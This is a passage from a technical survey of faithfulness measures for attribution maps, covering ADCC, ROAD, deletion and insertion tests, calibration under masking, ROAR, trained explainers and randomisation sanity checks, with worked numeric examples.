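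ADCC can also rate an uninformative map about as highly as a real one. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) tests a map called HalfCAM, which is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, so masking with it only dims the picture. Its Complexity is 0.5 and its Coherency is 1. If dimming barely lowers the network's confidence, its ADCC approaches 0.75, about the same as Grad-CAM's in the table. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, HalfCAM did about as well as real methods on both Average Drop and ADCC.

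Domeniconi and colleagues replace Average Drop in the formula with ROAD and call the result ARCC. ROAD removes pixels in two orders, from the most important down and from the least important up, and averages the difference in confidence. HalfCAM ranks nearly all pixels equally, so the two orders are arbitrary and the difference is close to zero, which brings the harmonic mean close to zero too. They also checked each measure against two sets of artificial images for which they knew, or could compute, which parts mattered. Average Drop had the lowest correlation with the known answers on both sets.

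The evidence that ARCC is better than plain ROAD is weaker. ARCC did better on the ARCC paper's own images, but these contain many very small shapes, so compact maps are correct by design. The two measures did about equally well on the other set, FunnyBirds. ARCC also keeps the equal weights, and its harmonic mean is not meaningful when a map's ROAD score is negative.

### Subtracting the drop of a similar class

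A different complaint about confidence drops is that they ignore where the lost confidence goes. Hiding the body of a blue grosbeak lowers the network's confidence in that species, but it would do the same for other blue birds. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Finer-CAM*, therefore subtract the drop of the most similar class. They mask a fixed share of the pixels, starting with the most important, and compute

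relative confidence drop = (p_c − p_c*) − (p_d − p_d*)

where c is the class being explained, d is the similar class, and the star marks the confidence after masking. Here a large value is good, since the test removes the important region.

Suppose a network starts with a confidence of 0.7 in the grosbeak and 0.2 in a similar bird. One mask changes these to 0.4 and 0.1, with the rest going to other species. Another changes them to 0.4 and 0.5. The ordinary drop in the grosbeak's confidence is 0.3 for both masks. The relative drop, which measures how much the grosbeak's lead over the similar bird shrinks, is 0.2 for the first mask and 0.6 for the second, which hid what distinguished the two birds. Fixing the share of masked pixels also closes Fake-CAM's loophole, because every method then removes the same number of pixels.

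Zhang and colleagues introduced the measure together with Finer-CAM, which applies Grad-CAM or a similar method to the difference between two logits, S_c − γ·S_d, where γ sets the weight of the similar class. The default version averages over three similar classes with γ = 0.6. With 5% of pixels masked on a dataset of 525 bird species, the relative drop was 0.174 for Grad-CAM and 0.192 for Finer-CAM. The two barely differed on a standard deletion test, which tracks only the explained class as pixels are removed (0.079 and 0.076, where lower is better).

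The method and the measure are not independent, however, because comparing with the second-ranked class directly optimises the relative drop, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. That version had the highest relative drop, 0.198, but the same deletion score as Grad-CAM. Comparing with the fourth-ranked class gave a relative drop of 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM's. The relative drop suits someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over a particular rival. For other purposes, it should not be used to choose between a method built for that contrast and one that was not.

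### Keeping the same amount of each input

Fake-CAM and HalfCAM do well because they are allowed to keep more of the image than other methods. John and colleagues dealt with this in 2021 by rescaling all maps of an image to the same sum before masking, so that no method gained from marking a large area.

Text classifiers and language models have the same problem. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) examines existing measures for models that generate text one token at a time. In these measures, the tester masks words at random, with probabilities set by each word's attribution (scaled between 0 and 1), and records how far the model's output distribution moves. *Soft sufficiency* is high if the output stays close to the original when important words are more likely to be kept, and *soft comprehensiveness* is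 high if the output moves a lot when important words are more likely to be masked.

A method with higher average attributions keeps more words. On film reviews given to a Llama model, random attributions kept 80 words on average, while most real methods kept between 8 and 21. Random attributions scored 0.132 on soft sufficiency, while the established methods in the comparison scored between 0.032 and 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, scored higher than random attributions (0.138), and it kept 62 words.

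Their correction raises every attribution to a power α, chosen separately for each map so that the average reaches a target π:

(1 / m) · Σ_i s_i^α = π

Here m is the number of words and s_i is the attribution of word i. For example, attributions of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have an average of 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with an average of 0.53. The ranking stays the same, but the expected number of kept words changes. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve. (An attribution of exactly zero stays at zero for any positive α, so a map with many zeros cannot reach a high target.)

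With this control, random attributions had the lowest average sufficiency on both language models tested, as they should. The comprehensiveness results are less reassuring, because random attributions still beat three of the eight real methods on one model and two on the other. On one set of short film reviews, they had the highest comprehensiveness score of all. Huang and Chan also found that real methods mostly beat random ones only when more than half of the words remained. They could not tell whether the models need more context or the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

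The control removes an unfair advantage, but the masked inputs are still unnatural. Zeroing a word's internal representation produces an input unlike ordinary text, just as blacking out pixels produces an unusual photograph.

### What calibration does to the measure

Average Drop also depends on how confident the network tends to be. For example, a two-class network might classify two images with the rival class's logit fixed at 0. Masking with method A's maps lowers the predicted class's logit from 10 to 4 on the first image and leaves it at 2 on the second. Masking with method B's maps leaves it at 10 on the first image and lowers it from 2 to 1 on the second. The Average Drop is 0.9 for A and 8.5 for B, so A looks far better. Temperature scaling with T = 3 reverses the ranking, changing the Average Drop to 9.0 for A and 5.9 for B.

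A natural response is to calibrate the network first. *Calibrate to Interpret* (Scafarto, Posocco and Bonnefoy, 2022) calibrated VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet classifiers on unmasked images, using temperature scaling and another standard method, and compared the attribution maps before and after. The maps changed most for RISE and Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a mask that lowers the class score. Both methods use the network's output probabilities. Early tests with Grad-CAM showed little effect, as expected for a method that explains logits.

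Scafarto and colleagues ran deletion tests to check whether the new maps were more faithful. They rescaled each curve to start at 1 because calibration had lowered the initial confidence. The calibrated versions of RISE and Meaningful Perturbation improved most. Random maps gave similar curves before and after calibration, so the rescaling probably did not cause the improvement.

The weak point is that masking methods and masking tests mostly use the network's confidence on *masked* images. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, show why calibration on ordinary images is not enough. They start from the predictive power of a set of features S, which is the improvement in the average loss when the network sees S instead of a fully masked input:

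v(S) = E[loss with everything masked] − E[loss with only S visible]

With the usual training loss, −log P for the correct class, this splits into three terms:

v(S) = D(P_Y ‖ f_∅) + I(f_S; Y) − CE(f_S)

The first term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class frequencies P_Y and the network's output f_∅ for a fully masked input. This divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The second term is the mutual information between the network's output for S and the true label Y, which is how much that output reduces uncertainty about the label. The third is the calibration error on inputs where only S is visible. It is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true class frequencies at a given output and that output, so its values can't be compared with the expected calibration error defined earlier.

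The result follows from a known fact about this loss. A classifier's average loss equals the entropy of the labels, minus the information in its output, plus its calibration error. If a fully masked input always looks the same, the output for it carries no information, and its loss is the entropy plus the first term. Subtracting one loss from the other cancels the entropy. (A blurred image still differs from other blurred images, so with blur the first term needs a correction for the information that remains.)

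The third term can make the predictive power negative even when the visible features are informative. Suppose two classes are equally common and a network outputs 0.5 for each when everything is masked. With only S visible, it predicts the right class 80% of the time but always with a confidence of 0.99. The information in its output is 0.19 and the calibration error is 0.43, so the predictive power is −0.24. S therefore scores lower than no features at all, even though it allows 80% accuracy. If the network gave those predictions a confidence of 0.8, the calibration error would be zero and the predictive power would be 0.19.

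### A separate temperature for each level of masking

Decker and colleagues' remedy, ReCalX, is temperature scaling with a temperature that depends on how much of the input is missing. Decker, Tresp and Buettner (2025), in *Why Uncertainty Calibration Matters for Reliable Perturbation-based Explanations*, an earlier workshop version, set out the steps:

1. Divide the share of masked features into ten equal ranges, from 0–10% to 90–100%.
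2. For each range, take 200 validation images and give each one ten random masks with that share of features missing.
3. Find the temperature that minimises the average loss on these 2,000 masked images.
4. When an attribution method runs the network on a masked image, divide the logits by the temperature for that range.

The next table gives the largest calibration error at any level of masking for four ImageNet classifiers, with black as the replacement value.

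| Network | No recalibration | Ordinary temperature scaling | ReCalX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.418 | 0.181 | 0.013 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.377 | 0.264 | 0.010 |
| ViT (a Vision Transformer) | 0.262 | 0.306 | 0.008 |
| SigLIP (an image–text model) | 0.201 | 0.148 | 0.030 |

Ordinary temperature scaling helped three of the networks and made ViT worse. It also raised the largest error in seven of eight tests on tabular data. The errors usually grew as more features went missing, but ResNet50's were worst at low levels of masking, so no single temperature would suit every level. The errors also depended on the replacement value. With blur instead of black, ViT's largest error was only 0.037 before any recalibration, while ResNet50's stayed at 0.416.

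Better calibration is meant to improve explanations, so the more important tests compare the explanations. Decker and colleagues ranked the columns of tabular datasets by Shapley values, removed the top columns and retrained the network. On an electricity dataset, removing the top three columns raised the loss by 33% with the ReCalX ranking and by 24% with the original one. Wherever the two rankings differed on the four datasets shown, the ReCalX ranking led to the larger loss. Recalibration also made the maps of image classifiers less sensitive to tiny changes in the input. The workshop version reports closer agreement with the regions people consider important, which is evidence of plausibility but not of faithfulness.

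### Does the theory cover a single explanation?

The decomposition concerns averages over a dataset. For individual inputs, Decker and colleagues offer a separate bound. Let φ be the explanation of one prediction with d features, and φ* the explanation the network would have received if it were perfectly calibrated under every mask. With a probability of at least 1 − δ,

(1 / d) · ‖φ − φ*‖² ≤ 2·CE_max + √(8 · log(1/δ))

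where CE_max is the largest calibration error for any set of visible features. The left side is the average squared difference between the two explanations.

At a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the second term on the right is √(8 · 2.996), or about 4.9. No feature can change a probability by more than 1, so its Shapley value lies between −1 and 1. Two such values differ by at most 2, so the average squared difference is at most 4. Any two explanations therefore satisfy the bound, even if the calibration error is zero. For ResNet50, ReCalX lowers the right side from about 5.7 to 4.9, which is still above 4.

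Accepting a higher failure probability δ does not help much, because the second term falls below 4 only when δ exceeds 0.135. To guarantee an average squared difference of 0.01, which is still large when an image has many features, δ would have to be so close to 1 that the guarantee held in only about one in 80,000 cases. The support for ReCalX on single predictions therefore comes from the experiments.

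Those experiments also don't settle whether the new maps describe the original network or the corrected one. ReCalX applies different temperatures to lightly and heavily masked inputs, so methods that combine both, such as Shapley values and LIME, can rank the features differently after the correction. The new ranking may better reflect how much information each feature carries about the true label, which would improve its score on the retraining test. But the clinic that passes cases to a doctor when confidence is below 0.9 uses the uncorrected probabilities, so its staff need an explanation of the uncorrected network.

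## How do deletion and insertion tests work, and what distorts them?

A deletion test removes an input's features from most to least important, as ranked by the attribution method, and tracks how fast the network's score for the class falls. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the features in the same order. Every method has to remove or restore the same number of features at each step, so a method can't score well by keeping almost the whole image, as Fake-CAM does. But both tests run the network on inputs unlike its training data, and changing what replaces the removed features can move a method from first place to last.

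### The procedure

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced the two tests in 2018, in the paper that presented RISE. The steps are:

1. Rank the features by attribution, from highest to lowest.
2. For deletion, start from the original input and replace the highest-ranked features with a neutral value. For insertion, start from an input in which every feature has a neutral value and put the highest-ranked features back.
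3. Run the network and record its score for the class.
4. Continue down the ranking until every feature is gone (deletion) or back (insertion).
5. Plot the score against the share of features removed or restored, and compute the area under the curve.

With K equal steps and recorded scores s_0 to s_K, the trapezoid rule gives

Area = (1 / K) · Σ_{k=1}^{K} (s_{k−1} + s_k) / 2

A small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve count as good. Petsiuk and colleagues recorded the class probability, replacing deleted pixels with black and starting insertion from a blurred copy of the image. A 224 by 224 photograph has 50,176 pixels, so testers usually delete or insert them in batches.

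Pixel flipping is an older name for much the same procedure as deletion. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes it as removing features from the most to the least relevant while monitoring the output, either for one input or averaged over a dataset.

The usual measures for text are comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which DeYoung and colleagues proposed in 2020. Comprehensiveness is how much the class probability falls when the tester removes the top-ranked words, so higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when the tester keeps only those words, so lower is better, despite the name. For a fixed number of words, comprehensiveness uses one point of the deletion curve and sufficiency one point of the insertion curve.

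### The tests on the three-feature model

Take again the score s(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + 0.1·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with zero as the replacement value. Integrated gradients gives (0.5, 0.5, 0.1). If x1 wins the tie, the order is x1, x2, x3. Removing x1 leaves the score at 1.1, removing x2 as well lowers it to 0.1, and removing x3 lowers it to 0. The deletion area is

(1/3) · [(1.1 + 1.1)/2 + (1.1 + 0.1)/2 + (0.1 + 0)/2] = 0.583

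The input gradient gives (0, 0, 0.1), so its order is x3, x1, x2. The table also includes a third order, which none of the methods discussed earlier produces at this input.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 (integrated gradients) | 1.1, 1.1, 0.1, 0 | 0.583 | 0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.85 |
| x3, x1, x2 (input gradient) | 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0 | 0.85 | 0, 0.1, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.583 |
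| x1, x3, x2 | 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 0 | 0.883 | 0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 | 0.883 |

Integrated gradients beats the input gradient on both tests, which seems right, since x3 contributes only 0.1 to the score. No single order is best on both tests, however. The third order has the best possible insertion area but the worst possible deletion area. Once x1 is back, x2 adds nothing, so inserting x2 last restores the score fastest, but lowering it fastest requires removing x1 and x2 together.

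Restoring the top k features to a blank input produces the same input as removing all the others from the original, if the replacement value is the same. The insertion curve is then the curve for deleting the *least* important features first, read from right to left, and the two areas are equal. For the integrated gradients order, the score starts at 1.1 and becomes 1.0, 1.0 and 0 after removing x3, then x2, then x1, which gives an area of 0.85.

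Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) write in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that the insertion area equals one minus the deletion area when both use the same replacement. This holds for their deletion formula, which removes the lowest-ranked features first and records how much the output has changed. Any row of the table shows that it does not hold for the ordinary deletion test.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency depend on how many top-ranked features are removed or kept. With only the top feature, the gradient order has better comprehensiveness, because removing its first feature, x3, lowers the score by 0.1, while removing x1, which integrated gradients ranks first, does not lower it. With the top two features, integrated gradients has better comprehensiveness, with a drop of 1.0 compared with 0.1 for the gradient order. Using the area under the whole curve avoids choosing a cut-off,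 but it can hide where two methods differ.

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) points out that both areas also depend only on the order of the attributions, not their sizes. The maps (0.5, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5, 0.49) get identical areas, though a reader would draw very different conclusions about x3. Some other measures, including infidelity and MAS, do use the sizes. MAS weights each removal by the size of the attribution.

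### Inputs unlike the training data

The score can fall because the network has lost something it relied on, or because the masked input is so strange that the output no longer means much. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most serious flaws of pixel flipping. Its experiments compared random noise with the attribution methods as if it were another method, because isolating pixels from their neighbours can lower the score even when the pixels are unimportant.

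Brima and Atemkeng (2024), in *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, found that random masks in some cases did better than established attribution methods on brain scans and chest X-rays. They compared the methods using softmax information curves, a relative of the insertion test that plots the class probability against the amount of image information restored.

A method that marks scattered pixels may gain from this flaw. On two image classifiers, Samek and colleagues found that integrated gradients had by far the fastest initial fall in pixel flipping, after which its curve stagnated. They connect this with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that fool a network. Occlusion did not have this problem, and neither did layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network and divides it among the units that contributed.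 A fast initial fall therefore doesn't prove that a map has found the evidence for the class. (ReCalX corrects the network's confidence on masked inputs, but it cannot restore a pattern that the masking has disrupted.)

### The replacement value can reverse a ranking

No replacement value is neutral for every image. Replacing pixels with black does not remove a black cat, because the silhouette stays intact. Patches from other photographs may contain objects of other classes, and plain patches can push some networks towards a particular class, such as "checkerboard".

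Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, give an example of how much the choice can matter. They ranked three methods with two kinds of replacement and both orders of removal:

| Replacement | Most important first, best to worst | Least important first, best to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Content from a random training image | Integrated gradients, LRP, input gradient | LRP, input gradient, integrated gradients |
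| Inpainting by a diffusion model | LRP, input gradient, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, input gradient |

Integrated gradients ranks first in two of the four tests and last in the other two, so a paper that reported only one test could present it as the best method or the worst.

To find out which design choices matter most, Blücher and colleagues removed random patches and measured the area under the curve for the original class. A large area means that the prediction survives masking, and they take this as a sign that the network's output on masked images is reliable. The replacement method affected the area most, with an average spread of 0.188, followed by the number of patches (0.074), the network (0.055) and patch shape (0.037).

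How a network affects the test results depends partly on its training. Two ResNet-50 classifiers responded very differently to patches filled with the average colour of the dataset. One had been trained on images altered in elaborate ways, and it still confidently predicted the correct class when much of the image was missing.

However, a prediction can also survive masking because the masking hides very little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring image segments to mask them. Filling each segment with its own mean colour changed the predictions less than using one colour for all segments, and the gap grew as the segments became smaller. This is probably because a small segment is nearly uniform, so its mean colour is close to the original pixels. A score based on how well predictions survive cannot distinguish this from a replacement that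 removes the evidence cleanly.

Blücher and colleagues' remedy for the conflicting rankings is to subtract one area from the other:

Symmetric relevance gain = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

If both tests use the same replacement, this is the insertion area minus the deletion area. If a replacement lowers the score regardless of feature order, it shrinks both areas, and the subtraction removes much of that shared effect. In the three-feature model, the difference is 0.267 for the integrated gradients order, −0.267 for the gradient order, and 0 for the order x1, x3, x2, which was best on one test and worst on the other.

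With this measure, the rankings were consistent across 40 combinations of replacement method, patches and network. That is an advantage, but it doesn't show that the rankings are correct, because a measure that always ranked blurrier maps higher would be consistent too.

Møller and colleagues also subtract the deletion area from the insertion area, but their standard version uses black for deletion and blur for insertion, so the shared effect may not cancel. They repeated the test on ConvNeXt with noise, black and blur. Three methods kept the same order, but their own method, Ra-NEM, led RISE by 0.199 with black and only 0.063 with blur. The size of a lead may therefore depend more on the replacement than on the methods, even when the ranking stays the same.

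### Retraining after removal

If masked images are a problem because the network has never seen any, one solution is to train a network on them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed this method, called ROAR ("remove and retrain"), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The tester computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels with a fixed value, trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. A larger drop in accuracy counts in favor of the attribution method. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each share of pixels, so comparing ten methods at five shares would require training 250 networks.

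A retrained network has learned from images with missing pixels, so its accuracy should fall only if the removed pixels carried information about the class. Hooker and colleagues removed features from artificial data, starting with the uninformative ones. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until they had removed 75% of all features and started removing the informative ones.

*GANMEX* (2020) objects that a retrained network is a different network, and describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method identifies the key features of the *dataset*. Suppose a classifier recognises cars by the road, and an accurate map marks the road. ROAR removes the road from every image, the new network learns to recognise the cars themselves, and accuracy hardly changes, so the accurate map gets a poor score. A map that marked both the car and the road would score better, though the original network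 never used the car.

Hooker and colleagues also noted that if several features are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. This could matter a great deal for images, where neighbouring pixels are often nearly redundant. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) applied ROAR to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For integrated gradients and two other methods, accuracy did not drop until 70% of the pixels were removed. Those methods may have missed the important pixels, or the retrained networks may have compensated for many small gaps. Grad-CAM, which produces smooth maps, did slightly better than the finer-grained InputIBA, but smoothing the InputIBA maps brought their results close to Grad-CAM's.

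### Masks that reveal the class

Retraining also creates a new problem, because the retrained network can learn from the shape of the removed area. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a network that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so ROAR blacks it out. The retrained network can then find the answer from which side is black. Its accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

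They express this in terms of mutual information. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after removal. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side determines how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which is what the test should measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The third is the class information that the mask adds when the altered image is already known.

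In the left-or-right example with equally common classes, the remaining pixels carry no class information and the mask carries one bit. If the removed pixels are visibly black, anyone can read the mask from the image, so the third term is 0 and one bit leaks. If the filling hides the mask completely, the third term is one bit and cancels the mask's bit, so nothing leaks.

Rong and colleagues therefore wanted to fill in the removed pixels in a way that makes the mask hard to detect. Their *noisy linear imputation* sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its neighbours. Many of those neighbours may also be missing, so the method solves for all the missing pixels at once. It then adds a little noise, because an unusually smooth patch would reveal the mask.

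The resulting test, ROAD ("remove and debias"), made the rankings from the two orders of removal much more consistent. Retraining made little difference once the filling hid the mask, so ROAD skips it, which reduces computation by up to 99%. Unlike ROAR, ROAD therefore also tests the network that made the prediction.

### Both tests reward blurry maps

Later work found a bias in ROAR that ROAD did not remove. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023, revised 2026), Song, Cha and Seo blurred attribution maps without using the image or the network. Across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal, blurring improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD. Replacing each value in a map with the largest one nearby improved the score in 74 and 76 comparisons, respectively.

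They argue from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A blurred map cannot contain more information about the network than the original map, so a better score does not prove that the map is more informative. But averaging can suppress noise and order the remaining information better, so a blurred map could still be the better *ranking*.

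A comparison of two random baselines is harder to dismiss. Song and colleagues removed half of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, then retrained the network. Accuracy was 71.0% after they removed random pixels and 28.2% after they removed one random rectangle. Neither baseline used information about the network, yet the rectangle did far better by ROAR's standard because a large block can hide a whole bird, while scattered gaps are easy to fill in from the surrounding pixels.

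They also prove that ROAR can give a better score to a map that contains no information about the model. In their example, the input is two coin flips and the label equals the first. The original map marks whichever flip the model treats as important, which is the first one half of the time. Another map always marks the first flip, regardless of the model. With this second map, ROAR always removes the only flip that determines the label, so the uninformative map scores better.

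Song and colleagues would keep ROAR and ROAD but recommend reporting how smooth each method's masks are alongside its score. Without post-processing, smoothness alone accounted for between 82% and 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy among methods, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed. This is a correlation, and good maps might happen to be smooth. Still, a comparison between a smooth method such as Grad-CAM and a pixel-level method needs a check that the smooth one does not score higher only because its masks are smooth. One simple check is to blur the pixel-level maps until they are about as smooth and run the test again.

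### Filling the gaps with realistic content

Generative models can fill occluded regions of an image with natural-looking content. *IBO* (2024) does this for microscope images of tissue, where a black square would look nothing like the training data. It fills the regions with new tissue using a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

Even when the replacement content is realistic, it is unclear what "removing" a feature means. If the tester removes a dog's head and leaves its body, a good generative model may well fill the gap with another dog's head. The prediction then stays the same even if the network relied on the head. If the model fills the gap with something else, that content may be evidence for another class. Blücher and colleagues suggest averaging over several fillings, but the computation required grows in proportion to the number of fillings.

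Their table above includes diffusion inpainting, and both of its rankings differ from those for content from training images. More realistic images therefore did not make the two orders of removal agree. Filling a region based on the rest of the image is suitable for testing what information the region adds to its surroundings, but testing what happens when its content is gone altogether requires a filling that does not depend on the surroundings.

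### Networks trained to accept masks

Another approach is to include masked inputs when training the network that will be deployed. This avoids the objection to ROAR, because the tested network is also the deployed one.

Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, trained an image classifier together with a second network that decides which pixels to mask. Noise with the same mean and spread as the image fills the masked regions, and the classifier learns from both masked and whole images. The cost in accuracy was small on ImageNet and larger on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes:

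| Dataset | Ordinary ResNet-18 | New classifier, whole images | New classifier, masked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.22% | 69.76% | 68.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.47% | 73.81% | 67.04% |

On 500 ImageNet photographs, their masks had an insertion area of 57.46 and a deletion area of 16.01, against 57.20 and 18.66 for occlusion maps of the same classifier. The insertion difference is too small to mean much. The deletion difference is larger, but the classifier had trained on masks from this generator, so it had more exposure to gaps of that shape than to those from the occlusion maps.

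The effects of the map and the network on the insertion area are hard to separate. When Formby and colleagues dropped the training penalty that makes the masks hide a good part of the image, the masks kept nearly everything, and the insertion area on CIFAR-100 fell from 61.06 to 27.35. These masks were less informative, but the classifier had also been trained with almost no missing pixels, which would lower the insertion area for any map.

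Deletion is more natural for language models that learn by filling in masked words. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, this way in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. During training, a mask symbol replaces some of the tokens (words or parts of words), so the model learns to handle their absence. A token's attribution is the fall in the output's logit when the mask symbol replaces that token. This satisfies a condition that Madsen and colleagues call *validity*, which requires the changes that define an attribution to be of a kind used in training.

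The model scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar open models, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. The comparison covers the whole design, including a layer of human-readable concepts, so it does not measure how much training with masks alone lowers performance.

Familiar masks make the network's output on masked inputs more reliable, but an attribution method can still be inaccurate. For example, removing one token at a time is single-feature occlusion, which ranks the features of the three-feature model in the same order as the input gradient. That order did worse than integrated gradients on both tests, and unfamiliar inputs were not the cause.

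### Methods trained to maximise the areas

If the areas define a good map, a method can search directly for the ranking with the best areas. Two methods published in 2026 train a separate network, the explainer, to produce such rankings.

Møller and colleagues' Ra-NEM trains an explainer by keeping the top k pixels for a random k, filling the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusting the explainer to raise the class probability. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four classifiers, its insertion area minus its deletion area averaged 0.494. RISE averaged 0.422. IBA, an occlusion method that could be tested on only three of the classifiers, averaged 0.455. Ra-NEM scored highest on three of the four classifiers but came fifth on VGG16, 0.139 behind RISE. Møller and colleagues suspect this is because Ra-NEM predicts a map from what it learned in training, whereas most of the other methods work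 out each map from the network's response to that image.

The test photographs were not used to train Ra-NEM, so it did not simply memorise them. However, its training used the same black and blur replacements as the test. Its high score shows that it is good at finding small sets of pixels that keep the probability high when the other pixels are blacked out or blurred. This is useful to someone who wants such a set, but it is weak evidence that the map describes how the network processed the whole photograph.

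Ra-NEM's results on other measures add only a little support for it. On ResNet-50, blacking out pixels in Ra-NEM's order changed the predicted class after 16.8% of the pixels, compared with 24.2% for RISE. This measure is similar to the deletion test, so a method trained for deletion should do well on it. Ra-NEM also had the most stable maps of the nine methods. It passed a randomisation test, which checks that maps change when random weights replace the learned ones, but integrated gradients and several others had scores at least as close to the ideal of zero.

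Schinagl and colleagues' method, AHA, ranks regions of a grid during training instead of single pixels. They warn that ranking pixels would let the explainer exploit fine patterns that target the network's weaknesses. They also vary the size and position of the grid and penalise isolated peaks in the map. The need for these precautions is evidence that a ranking can get a good area under the deletion or insertion curve by exploiting such weaknesses.

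They compared AHA with three other methods on 5,000 photographs and a Vision Transformer. MDA searches for the best order and sizes for each image separately, so it also optimises the measure. TIS and ViT-CX are masking methods that do not. Higher is better in every column:

| Method | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD | MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | 0.486 | 0.463 | 0.174 |
| TIS | 0.565 | 0.543 | 0.230 |
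| MDA | 0.624 | 0.498 | 0.497 |
| AHA | 0.716 | 0.555 | 0.471 |

AHA leads TIS by 0.151 on the measure it optimises but by only 0.012 on ROAD. MDA beats TIS on the first measure but loses to it on ROAD. Most of the advantage from optimising the areas therefore disappears when the removed pixels are filled in differently, even though ROAD is still a removal test. MAS favours both optimised methods, and MDA, which also searches for the best sizes, comes first.

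Which method leads on the optimised measure also depends on the protocol. On all 50,000 validation photographs, averaged over black, grey and blurred replacements, TIS scored 0.496 and AHA 0.473. AHA took the lead, at 0.527, only after three extra optimisation steps on each test photograph.

AHA also did about as well as MDA at outlining objects in photographs, but that is evidence only of plausibility. In a more telling experiment, Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier to rely on a white circle they had added to photographs of sunglasses. The explainer had been trained on the original classifier, and at first it marked the features that usually identify sunglasses. Its maps shifted towards the circle only after extra optimisation steps on the retrained classifier. Without those steps, AHA doesn't run the classifier to make a map, so it can produce a convincing but outdated explanation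 if the network has changed.

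## Does the explanation depend on what the network learned, and is it stable?

A map that stays the same when the network changes, as AHA's did at first, cannot explain what the network has learned. Randomisation tests check for this fault and can rule out a method for some uses, but they cannot show which of the remaining methods is best. Stability cannot show this either, because a map that never changes is also perfectly stable.

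### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests. The first measures how similar an image's map is before and after learned weights are replaced with random ones. They randomised the whole network at once, each layer separately, and layers cumulatively from the output layer down.

In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels and trains a network of the same design until it predicts the shuffled label for more than 95% of the training images. This network can only memorise the labels, so it does no better than guessing on new images. If its maps resemble those of a network trained on the true labels, the method does not show how images and labels are related.

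Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between two maps in four ways. Two use Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the ranking of pixels by attribution, either with signs or with absolute values. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares the maps patch by patch, and the fourth compares the directions of their edges.

The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed the layer-randomization test. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU during the backward pass, failed because its maps hardly changed no matter how many layers were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's map by the guided backpropagation map, also failed.

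For some methods, the result depended on the measure. With integrated gradients, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. The rank correlation of absolute values stayed high, and the outline of a bird was still visible in the map. Grad-CAM's pass is also less clear, because by SSIM its maps on the ImageNet network stayed about as similar to the originals as those of guided backpropagation.

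The bird's outline comes from the input. Integrated gradients multiplies an average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero whatever the network's weights are. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map. They also found that conclusions from images do not transfer directly to text.

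### Why an edge detector can look like an explanation

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained network. Adebayo and colleagues found that some attribution maps, especially those from guided backpropagation, look strikingly similar to its output. Such maps look plausible because the edges in a photograph often trace the object.

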